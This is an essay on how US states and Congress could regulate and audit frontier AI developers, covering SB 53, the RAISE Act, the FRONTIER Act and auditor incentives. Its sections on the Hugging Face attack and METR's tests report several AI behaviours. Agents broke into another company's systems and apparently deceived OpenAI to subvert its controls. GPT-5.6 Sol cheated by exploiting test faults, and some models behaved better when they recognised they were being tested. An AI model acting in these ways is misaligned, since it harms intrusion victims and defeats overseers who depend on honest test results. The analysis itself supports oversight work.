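Rules on internal use cover what a developer does with a model inside the company, often before releasing it. They fill a large gap, because about 95% of the agents that METR linked to the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI said it had never intended to sell. A rule that applied only from release would not have covered that model. Outsiders are unlikely to notice a breach, since no customer uses the model. SB 53 requires large developers to provide regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, but a regulator can't confirm a summary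 without logs or interviews. California's panel proposes that developers also disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. An auditor could check that figure against computing records, although it would measure the scale of the work better than its danger.

### Capability tests and how hard the testers tried

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model could cause harm if someone wanted it to, for instance by breaking into a well-defended network. An auditor with the logs can confirm that the test took place, but interpreting the result is much harder, even for specialists.

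METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited a fault in the test or used a method the task had forbidden. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

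| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, though all three come from the same model and the same tasks. METR considered none of them robust, but still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. An auditor could therefore confirm every step of this test and still have to rely partly on the developer to say what the result meant.

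The test itself may also be faulty. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a hacking test in which an estimated 30–40% of the tasks could not be completed in the intended way. METR thinks these tasks led agents to look widely for ways to cheat. Running this test would still have satisfied a rule that only required developers to run a recognised hacking test.

The model can also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that models sometimes recognised alignment tests and misbehaved less when they did. METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment.

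Passing a safety test is weaker evidence that a model is safe if dangerous models can recognise the test and behave well during it. Suppose that one model in ten is dangerous, that a test exposes nine dangerous models out of ten, and that safe models always pass. A pass then reduces the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 1%. If dangerous models recognise the test half the time and behave well whenever they do, the test exposes only 45% of them, and a pass reduces the chance only to almost 6%. If they always recognise it, the chance after a pass is still 10%, the same as before the test.

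METR was somewhat reassured by GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating and OpenAI's willingness to share its own reports of misbehaviour, because together they suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. METR might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. To tell whether the models were behaving better or hiding their misbehaviour, an outsider would need deep access to the developer's internal systems, which METR says a traditional test before release does not provide.

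Elicitation is the work of drawing out everything a model can do. A developer that does it poorly can mistake a dangerous model for a harmless one, so other safety decisions may depend on it. Outsiders also find it the hardest practice to judge. Logs show how many hours and how much computing the testers used, but a developer could increase both with attempts that were never likely to succeed.

The best way to check whether a developer tried hard enough to get the most out of its model is to let an outside team try. For example, OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual restrictions, along with access to the model's raw reasoning. If an outside team with such access gets much more out of a model than the developer did, the developer probably didn't try hard enough. If it gets no further, either the developer did well or both teams missed something, so the value of the comparison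 depends on how good the outside team is.

This testing reduces harm only if somebody acts on the results. Miranda Bogen, director of the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). Homewood and colleagues consider one option that would let a company proceed without delay even when a review finds that it broke its own framework. They suggest that more ambitious developers delay certain actions until they have fixed the most important failures.

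### Three claims an auditor might certify

An auditor's certificate could mean that the firm did what it said, that what it did was adequate, or that the model is safe. These claims need different evidence, and the auditor can be less confident of each than of the one before it.

Most existing arrangements cover only whether a firm did what it said it would do. Homewood and colleagues call this a compliance review and distinguish it from an adequacy review. California's 2026 laws on AI auditors define an audit as an assessment of the internal controls a firm needs to comply with state law, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. In its published framework, Anthropic promises outside reviews about once a year but limits them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety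 Frameworks* (2025) points out that these reviews leave open whether Anthropic's precautions work. OpenAI's framework provides for outside checks of security controls and stress tests of safeguards, but not for an audit of whether OpenAI follows the framework or assesses risks well.

In the payments company's case, a compliance auditor would compare the developer's test logs with its framework. The auditor could make a mistake if the framework was vague, the logs were incomplete or the staff kept quiet. But the auditor would be checking events that have already happened and have usually left evidence.

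To certify that the tests were adequate, the auditor would also have to decide what the developer should have tested. For example, the auditor would have to decide whether the developer should have tested an agent that was trying to collect a debt and had internet access, how many times it should have run the test, and how hard it should have tried to provoke bad behaviour. Auditors have no agreed standard for these decisions, so two competent auditors could examine the same evidence and disagree.

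To certify that the model is safe, the auditor would have to predict what it will do for every customer, with tools and instructions that nobody has tried. Testing can support only a limited prediction, especially about rare events. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent breaks into someone else's system once in every 100,000 tasks. If p is the chance of a break-in on each task, the chance of seeing none in n tasks is

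(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

If each task has a probability p of a break-in, the chance of seeing none in n tasks falls to 5% when pn is about 3. The auditor would therefore have to run about 300,000 tasks without a break-in to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000. At that rate, there would still be ten break-ins a day if customers ran a million tasks a day. The calculation assumes that the test tasks resemble the real ones and that the model behaves the same way on both.

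More access helps outsiders verify all three claims, but not equally. Logs and interviews might settle almost any dispute about whether a developer ran a test, but even complete access to a model would not reveal everything its future users will ask it to do. Lawmakers should therefore require every certificate to state which claim it covers, so that nobody mistakes proof that a developer kept its promises for proof that its model is safe.

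### What METR could establish about the Hugging Face attack

METR's inquiry shows how much an outside team can learn with unusually good access. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on site at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, as well as the messages the agents had exchanged, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

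METR's team had planned to stay for only two days. They started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR raised questions about the data, OpenAI invited the team back twice and eventually added almost 1,200 transcripts from a broader search. METR significantly expanded and revised its report as a result. A law that gave auditors a fixed visit and whatever files the developer chose would probably have produced a much less complete account.

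METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI supplied as free credits. California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* discusses that figure alongside the state's plan to certify independent verification organizations (IVOs), private auditors that a government has designated as competent to assess AI risks. An IVO without free credits would have to pay for this computing as well as its staff. That sum is small for a frontier developer but may not be for a new auditing firm.

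The team needed so much computing because the transcripts were too long for three people to read. It relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, though about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR caught several errors in the model's analysis and expected that others remained. It noticed no deliberate lies there but could not rule them out. Independent auditors could reduce this problem by using another company's model, if the developer let that model read its confidential data.

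METR could not run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had also closed that model to its own researchers. METR could not search OpenAI's infrastructure directly either, so it had to ask for data. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

METR and OpenAI had also agreed in advance which questions the inquiry would cover. It produced a detailed account of which models took part, what they did and why, but did not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards had been effective or whether its planned repairs would work. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published report, although METR said the report noted any removals important to its conclusions. METR had already warned, after testing GPT-5.6 Sol under similar restrictions, that the public should not treat such work as formal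 oversight.

### Which practices to mandate

| Group | Practices |
|---|---|
| Ready to mandate | Specific published frameworks with compliance checks, security of model weights, incident reports, staff reporting channels |
| Mandate with caution | Dangerous-capability tests, isolation of test environments, monitoring of agents, rules on internal use |
| Leave to liability | Effort spent on elicitation, how seriously staff investigate odd results, the judgement that a model is safe enough to release |

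An auditor can check the practices in the first group without settling any scientific dispute about AI. They are worth requiring now, but except for weight security, they reduce harm mainly by helping other people act. A law that required only these practices would have done little to prevent the break-in at the payments company.

The law should include the practices in the second group because they act more directly on the danger. It can require developers to carry them out, keep the logs out of the agents' reach, and give outsiders access. It should not treat a good result as proof of safety or reward developers for a low number of detected problems. Required tests may also draw engineers away from work that nobody measures, an effect Holmstrom and Milgrom described.

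For the third group, a safety rule would mostly produce paperwork. Strict liability can work better for harms the developer could pay for, like the payments company's loss, but a lawmaker should not rely on it for elicitation where the danger is a $300 billion catastrophe. Requiring the developer to let a capable outside team test the same model would give that team a chance to find what the developer's own staff missed, though it would not reveal how hard the staff had tried.

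## Writing the required practices into law

A legislature that knows which practices it wants to require must still decide how to write them into law. It can write detailed rules or broad principles, and it can set the standard itself or hold each developer to one the developer has published. It must also decide which developers to cover, whether they must act on a danger or only disclose it, and what the penalties are for a breach. California, New York and Illinois have all made these choices since September 2025, mostly in the same way.

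### What the three states require

SB 53 has applied in California since January 2026. New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. According to IAPP's *The New Frontier*, the two laws differed markedly in their definitions, duties and penalties until an amendment signed in March 2026 brought New York's into line with California's. The amended act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, takes effect the same month, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

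All three laws require a large frontier developer to publish a frontier AI framework, report publicly on each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Under SB 53, the framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides whether a model's abilities are dangerous, protects unreleased model weights, and manages the risks of using its models internally. The developer must review the framework at least once a year.

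Illinois' SB 315 adds yearly compliance audits of large frontier developers by an independent third party, starting in 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls it the first American law to require such audits. California dropped an audit requirement from SB 53. It would have started in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to a California Assembly analysis.

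Congress has considered going further. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months and barred states for three years from regulating how developers build models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The two then split the draft into smaller bills. The rules for frontier developers went into the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The table compares the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) with the California law and the text of New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

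| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force from January 2027 | A bill under revision |
| Who owes the heavier duties | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year | The same | Two tiers, set by revenue and spending on AI |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
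| Deadline if someone is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly, and for the largest developers a further assessment at least every six months |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $10 million per violation per day for breaking an emergency order that restricts a model; $1 million per violation per day for most other breaches |
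| Who can sue for it | State Attorney General | State Attorney General | US Attorney General and participating state ones |

Neither California's law nor New York's lets a victim sue over a breach of its duties, but both leave existing rights to sue in place. In the two-precaution model's terms, both states have added a rule to liability instead of offering immunity in exchange for compliance.

### Which developers to cover

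The American laws and the federal bill all start from the same computing threshold, 10^26 operations. A developer knows roughly how much computing it will use before it starts training, so it can tell whether the law will apply. But computing is only a rough guide to danger, and better training methods could produce the same abilities with less of it. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions every year from January 2027, though only the legislature can adopt them. The FRONTIER Act would let a new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, raise but not lower the thresholds without going back to Congress. If a model trained with less computing proved able to help someone make a pathogen, the official could not bring its developer under the Act.

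The revenue threshold exempts small companies, but a laboratory can train a dangerous model before it sells anything. OpenAI never intended to sell the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. In California, a laboratory that has raised $5 billion and trained a frontier model but earned nothing does not count as a large developer, so it does not have to have a framework or send the state any summaries of the risks from internal use.

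The FRONTIER Act comes closer to covering this laboratory because it also counts spending. A large developer is one that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and earned more than $50 million. A very large one has spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion. But a developer must meet both the spending and the earnings thresholds, so the laboratory with no sales is still not covered. A drafter could include it by making high spending alone sufficient.

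Smaller frontier developers in California and New York must still publish a basic report on each model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the fines in both laws apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that hid an incident would break the law without owing a penalty under it.

### Who writes the standard

SB 53 requires each large developer to follow its own framework. The Attorney General can seek a fine if a developer doesn't, but cannot seek one because the framework is weak, as long as it describes the developer's approach to all ten subjects.

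This can punish the more careful company. Suppose one developer promises to run its hacking tests 1,000 times before each release, while a competitor promises to test "where appropriate". If both skip the tests, the state has a strong case against the first and almost none against the second. This gives developers a reason to make their promises vaguer in the next version.

A developer can also change its commitments. SB 53 gives it 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework and a justification. A developer about to miss a commitment could apparently weaken it, release the model, and publish the change afterwards. Staff and journalists could at least question the justification. A legislature could close this gap by requiring developers to publish a weaker commitment some weeks before it takes effect.

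New York's amended act requires slightly more than California's law. The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, not just how it "approaches" it. Before the amendment, the New York State Senate's text required a safety protocol to specify reasonable protections that, if carried out, would appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm, so a court could have found the protocol itself inadequate.

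The usual defence of self-written frameworks is that detailed rules would soon be out of date. Andrew Freedman argues that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work." He has an interest in the question, because he heads Fathom, which advocates a competitive market of independent verifiers. The Hugging Face attack supports his argument. If a statute had named the hacking test OpenAI was using, every developer would have had to run it, including the large share of tasks that nobody could complete in the intended way.

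But a legislature can avoid freezing the tests without leaving the whole standard to the developer. Here are four invented ways to require hacking tests:

| Wording of the duty | Who decides how much testing is enough | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| "Follow the testing plan you have published" | The developer | The developer can promise very little |
| "Publish and follow a plan that names the tests, the number of attempts, and the result that would stop a release" | The developer, within limits set by the state | The developer may choose a lenient stopping point |
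| "Run test X 1,000 times before release" | The state | The test may become useless |
| "Take reasonable care to test for hacking ability" | A court, afterwards | Nobody knows in advance what is enough |

The second wording is probably the best for capability tests. It requires the developer to make a promise that an auditor can check, without naming a test that could become obsolete. The FRONTIER Act takes roughly this approach. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks and would review them every year.

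Detailed rules suit practices that outsiders can already verify well. A 72-hour reporting deadline will not become obsolete as models improve, and a legislature can require an established security standard for model weights. Broad principles are most useful for failures that the people who wrote the rules did not foresee.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, combined a broad duty to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm with outside audits. In one version, described in a California Assembly analysis, the audits would have started in 2028, and a new state body could have updated the definition of covered models from 2027. The two parts would have complemented each other, because an auditor could have confirmed that a developer followed its safety plan, while the duty of care would still have applied if the plan was plainly inadequate.

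The difficulty was that nobody could say what reasonable care required, which is the uncertainty that Kolstad and colleagues wanted safety rules to reduce.

SB 53 kept the requirement to publish but dropped the duty of care. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that the law does not impose downstream liability on developers. The law mentions "due care" only in its opening findings, where the legislature says that collective safety will depend partly on it.

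### Disclosing a danger or acting on it

Suppose a pre-release test shows that a model will sometimes break into other companies' servers to finish a task. SB 53 requires the developer to publish a summary of that result and do whatever it committed to in its framework. If it made no commitment covering this case, SB 53 allows it to release the model.

Publication can still make the developer more careful. Customers may refuse to buy the model. If the agent later breaks into the payments company, the developer will find it hard to argue in court that nobody could have foreseen the break-in.

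These effects depend on who can read the disclosure. Transparency reports under SB 53 are public, whereas the EU's AI Act requires companies to make similar disclosures directly to regulators (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). Companies can give a regulator details that they would remove from a public report to protect trade secrets or security, but victims cannot use a report that only the regulator sees.

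California exempts its most useful reports, which are incident reports and summaries of the risks from internal use, from its public records law. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made the internal risk assessments public, according to the California Assembly. From January 2027, the state will publish a yearly summary of incidents without names. Galasso and Luo found that hidden reports had no effect on lawsuits over medical devices, which suggests that California's confidential reports will do little to strengthen liability. A legislature could keep technical details confidential but tell identifiable victims which company's model was involved.

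Many incidents will never be reported to the state. Late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident, so that losing control of a model or having its weights stolen counts only if someone is injured or killed. The break-in at the payments company would probably not qualify, because it injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage.

Even the Hugging Face attack might not qualify, since it is not known to have injured anyone. The remaining argument for reporting it would be that the agents deceived OpenAI to subvert its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. That could still be in dispute when the 15 days allowed for a report run out. The FRONTIER Act has a better definition for a law meant to give early warning. It removes the injury condition, so a developer would have to report any loss of control or theft of weights.

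The EU's AI Act also requires action from developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. It presumes that a model poses such risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Under Article 55, these developers must test their models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The duty to mitigate is a broad principle, so it is unclear how much is enough, but a developer cannot satisfy it merely by publishing a bad test result.

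The FRONTIER Act has two ways to make the largest developers act. First, an independent verification organization would judge whether the developer's precautions are adequate. They count as adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If they are inadequate, the organization would recommend corrections, and the developer would have 14 days to describe its response. Under the July text, a developer could be fined for failing to respond, but not for responding that it will do very little, unless the Under Secretary's regulations make the correction compulsory. The benchmark is also weak, because a model with enormous commercial benefits could pass while carrying a danger that the developer could have removed cheaply.

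Second, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing where the government would have to justify the order. This power to stop a release, which SB 53 lacks, doesn't cover dangers that are serious but not imminent.

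### What a breach should cost

Data Privacy + Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) calls SB 53's maximum of $1 million a high ceiling that is likely to encourage compliance. Whether it does depends on what a developer would save by breaking the law. A fine deters if

chance of having to pay × fine > saving from the breach

Suppose an incident report costs a developer $50,000 in staff and lawyers' time, and the fine for not reporting is $1 million (both numbers are invented). Reporting is then worthwhile if the developer thinks its chance of having to pay the fine is more than 5%. A fine of this size is therefore large enough to enforce most paperwork requirements, though a developer that also fears bad publicity from reporting would comply only if the chance of being caught were higher.

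Delaying a release is much more expensive than paying the fine. If a developer's framework promises two weeks of testing before release, and each day of delay costs $5 million in profit, skipping the tests saves $70 million. California's largest fine equals less than five hours of that profit, and New York's $3 million fine for a repeat violation equals a little over 14 hours.

| Penalty | Fine for skipping the tests | Chance of paying needed to deter |
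|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| Earlier draft of SB 53 | $10 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| FRONTIER Act, if the developer runs the tests two weeks late | $14 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| FRONTIER Act, if the developer goes a year without running them | $365 million | 19% |
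| EU AI Act, for a developer with yearly turnover of $10 billion | $300 million | 23% |

The FRONTIER rows assume that the violation continues until the developer runs the tests. The EU row uses the AI Act's maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models, which is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

If the tests cause a two-week delay, a $1 million fine that is certain to be imposed deters a developer from skipping them only if the delay would cost it less than about $71,000 a day. For a $3 million fine, the limit is about $214,000 a day. A prosecutor might count several violations, such as skipping the tests and making a misleading statement, and a developer could owe fines in more than one state. But it would take more than 70 maximum fines in California to exceed the saving in the example.

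Even a daily fine can be less than a developer earns by releasing a model before testing it. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill with a penalty of at least $1 million a day and says this is high enough to affect even the largest companies. But the developer in the example earns $5 million a day by releasing early. At the minimum penalty, it would release the model first, test it over the next two weeks, pay $14 million in fines, and still be $56 million better off.

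Besides the fine, a developer that skips the tests could make it easier for the payments company to prove negligence, and the publicity might drive customers away. If the developer expects to lose more than $70 million from these two effects, even a small fine is enough to deter it. But the incentive then comes from liability and reputation, which are weakest for the largest harms and for victims who are not customers.

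A legislature might respond by raising the fine. If the developer sees a 25% chance of having to pay, the fine in the example would have to exceed $280 million. But if developers write their own frameworks, a fine that large would give them a strong reason to promise less. They could avoid the risk of a fine by replacing a promise of two weeks' testing with a vaguer one. If fines are high, the state therefore also needs to set a minimum standard that developers cannot weaken.

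For duties that delay a release, an order to stop works better than a fine imposed after the developer has already profited from the breach. The FRONTIER Act would let the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction, and violating an emergency order would carry a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day. At the maximum, the expected fine would exceed the $5 million daily profit if the developer thought it had more than a 50% chance of paying. The government would probably catch most breaches because it would be watching one named model after issuing the order, though internal use would be harder to detect.

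The White House accord of September 2026 is at the other extreme. Since it is voluntary, a company that breaks it owes nothing.

### What Congress could change

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers. Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 among the bill's targets. States could still regulate deployers and apply general laws, which probably include ordinary tort law.

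Technology companies have wanted a single national standard. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes their trade association's claim that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate covers all state AI laws and rests on the association's own assumptions, so it is weak evidence of the cost of three frontier laws that share most of their definitions.

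The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws without Congress, using an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these is a statute.

On 19 November 2026, Trahan published an outline of a revised federal bill under which any state law more protective than the federal one would remain in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also require disclosure and audits when developers use AI systems to help build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and the full text was still unpublished in late November. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless both chambers pass it first. Democrats will control both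 chambers in the next Congress.

A federal minimum would let Illinois test whether yearly audits work while at least the basic duties applied in every other state. Someone would have to decide which state laws are more protective than the federal minimum. California's 15-day reporting deadline is plainly weaker than a federal deadline of 72 hours, but a state law with stricter audits and a narrower definition of an incident would be much harder to rank. Congress would therefore do better to have each duty compared separately.

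## Choosing, paying and checking the auditors

A law can require a developer to hire an auditor, as Illinois will from 2028, but the developer then becomes the auditor's customer. If the developer dislikes a report, it can hire a different auditor the next year.

An example with invented numbers shows how this affects what auditors report. An auditing firm makes a profit of $1 million a year from a developer and could keep the work for another four years, so the client's future business is worth $4 million. The firm finds a serious fault. If it reports the fault, it has a 40% chance of keeping the client. If it leaves the fault out, the chance is 90%. Honesty therefore costs the firm $2 million on average. A false report costs it something only if somebody finds out. If the chance of that is 5%, and the firm would lose $10 million in reputation and other clients, the expected cost is $500,000.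 The firm does better by keeping quiet. It has a financial reason to be honest only if

chance of discovery × cost of discovery > drop in the chance of keeping the client × value of the client's future business

A lawmaker could recheck enough reports to raise the chance of discovery above 20%. A penalty above $40 million would also work in theory, but a small auditing firm couldn't pay it. The lawmaker could instead take the choice of auditor away from the developer, which reduces the right-hand side to zero, so even a 5% chance of discovery is enough.

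Standards can slip even if no auditor lies. Two competent auditors may honestly disagree about whether a developer tested enough, and the developer can hire the one who is easier to satisfy. Over several years the stricter auditor loses clients to the more lenient one.

An auditor can lose access to developers as well as income. METR took no payment for its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, but it still needs developers to give it access. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, according to the news site CalMatters.

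### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from a two-year field experiment on factory pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the experiment and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required yearly environmental audits of factories with a high potential to pollute. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution and sent the readings to the state regulator.

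The researchers worked with the regulator and divided 473 factories at random into two groups. One group carried on as before. The other faced a new system:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, so the factory had no control over the money.
3. A separate technical team went back to a random sample of factories and repeated the auditor's measurements.
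4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the second team's.

Under the old system, auditors chosen by the factories reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine particles such as soot). Independent measurements showed that 59% did, so at least 52 of every 59 offending factories had passed their audit. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

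Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report that a factory met a pollution limit when it did not. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, which is good evidence that the incentives, rather than a lack of skill, had caused the false reports.

In response, the factories cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other group, where a standard deviation measures how widely readings normally vary between factories. The average cut was modest, but most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

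Because the researchers introduced the first three changes together, nobody can tell how much each one contributed. A lawmaker who copied only the random assignment might not get the same results.

### What could work for AI

Random assignment and central payment don't depend on what the auditor is measuring, so a legislature could adopt both for frontier AI. The main difference is that frontier AI has far fewer firms. If five developers shared three qualified auditors (both numbers invented), each auditor would audit every developer again within a few years, and might still hope for a job at one of them. Before drawing lots, the state would also have to exclude auditors who lacked the skills for a particular model.

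Repeating the measurement is harder in AI audits. A second team can check a pollution reading by putting its own instrument in the same chimney, though pollution varies from day to day. Only some of what an AI auditor reports can be checked in a similar way.

| What the auditor reports | Could a second team check it? |
|---|---|
| The developer ran the tests it promised | Yes, from the same logs |
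| Only listed staff could open the model's weights | Yes, if the developer keeps its access records |
| The model's score on a capability test | Partly, with the same saved model, tools and scoring rules |
| The tests were adequate | No, it could only give a second opinion |
| The model is safe to release | No, it could only give a second opinion |

Test scores depend on the scoring method. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied widely for this reason, and two honest auditors could differ as much. A bonus for agreeing with the second team, like the one in Gujarat, would then reward auditors for guessing which method that team would use.

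Rechecking should work well for the first two rows, as long as the law makes developers keep the logs and records as they stood on the day of the audit. A regulator could also have a developer plant a few known errors in the files it gives an auditor, then count how many the auditor finds. This would test how carefully auditors read, but not how good their judgement is.

The fall in pollution also depended on Gujarat's numerical limits and on a regulator that could punish factories for exceeding them. California has no equivalent for frontier AI. Under SB 53, an auditor could truthfully report that a developer's framework promises very little, and the developer would owe no penalty.

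### California's two laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. Neither requires developers to have audits, although the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests otherwise. The text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) expressly rules out any such requirement under that chapter, and AB 1405 regulates auditors without requiring anyone to commission an audit.

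AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors. From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit in California without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Covered audits concern compliance with state law, so a research group that only tests models for dangerous abilities may not have to register.

A registered auditor must refuse work if it has a financial or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. According to Mondaq, auditors also may not assess their own earlier work. Their reports must describe the scope and limits of the audit, the results, how to fix any deficiencies, and whether the audited firm followed its own safety standards. Auditors must keep the reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. Anyone can report an auditor for misconduct, and the state's Government Operations Agency can investigate,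 remove the auditor from the register, and refer the case to the Attorney General.

The legislature weakened the bill's limits on auditors taking jobs with the developers they audit. Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes a version that barred auditors from working for a firm within 12 months of auditing it. The final law forbids them to seek or accept a job there only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could apply to the developer within days of signing a favourable report.

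Accountants in good standing already count as meeting some of the independence and reporting rules, and the state's Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. Their profession has long been subject to discipline, but probably few accountants have tested a frontier model.

SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier of independent verification organizations (IVOs). The Government Operations Agency designates them and must consider whether each applicant can assess AI risks, has skilled staff, manages conflicts of interest, and stays free of control by the firm it assesses. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation on grounds such as misleading reports or poor cybersecurity.

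An IVO may accept market-rate payment from the developer, but the payment may not depend on the result. This rules out the crudest kind of bribe, but it doesn't address the $2 million loss in the earlier example, which comes from next year's contract. Every IVO must send the state a yearly report on its methods and on changes to its funding, but the law doesn't require the report to include what the IVO found at any developer.

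Executive Order N-9-26, which Newsom signed on 18 September, brought some of the dates forward.

| | Deadline in the statute | Deadline under the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the requirements for becoming an IVO | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Open the register of auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December or 1 May 2027 |
| Ban unregistered auditors | 1 January 2029 | No change |

Mondaq's summary of the order gives both dates for the register. December seems more likely, because Mondaq also says the order moves some deadlines by about a year. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, says the bill takes effect on 1 January, but no auditor can become an IVO until the agency has published its requirements.

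### The plan to put verifiers inside laboratories

The order also asked the agency to work with outside experts on stronger measures and report by 16 November. According to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*, one proposal was to make frontier developers host an IVO on site for regular audits and evaluations.

A resident audit team has a chance to notice what has changed at a developer, while a visiting auditor's findings can soon go out of date, as they would have at OpenAI in July. But auditors who share an office with the developer's staff for months may come to see its problems the way the staff do. CalMatters reported that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September calling for standards for independent evaluators.

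The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated the day of the deadline, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Newsom presented it in Washington two days later. Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) describes an 85-page plan meant partly to make sure auditors assess risks accurately instead of putting on "regulatory theater".

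The published summaries of the plan don't mention on-site verifiers. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, but not a permanent presence in the laboratory. The longer list in CalMatters doesn't include one either. The plan proposes that licensed IVOs carry out continuing assessments with "sufficient access" to models and give the state their unredacted findings. Depending on how a legislature defined sufficient access, this could mean anything from a few scheduled visits to something close to a resident team.

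The plan would also let the state revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence or expertise. It suggests that California consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors, which is the part of the plan closest to the Gujarat system. Officials could still favour some auditors if they chose each one individually, so a lottery among qualified auditors would be safer.

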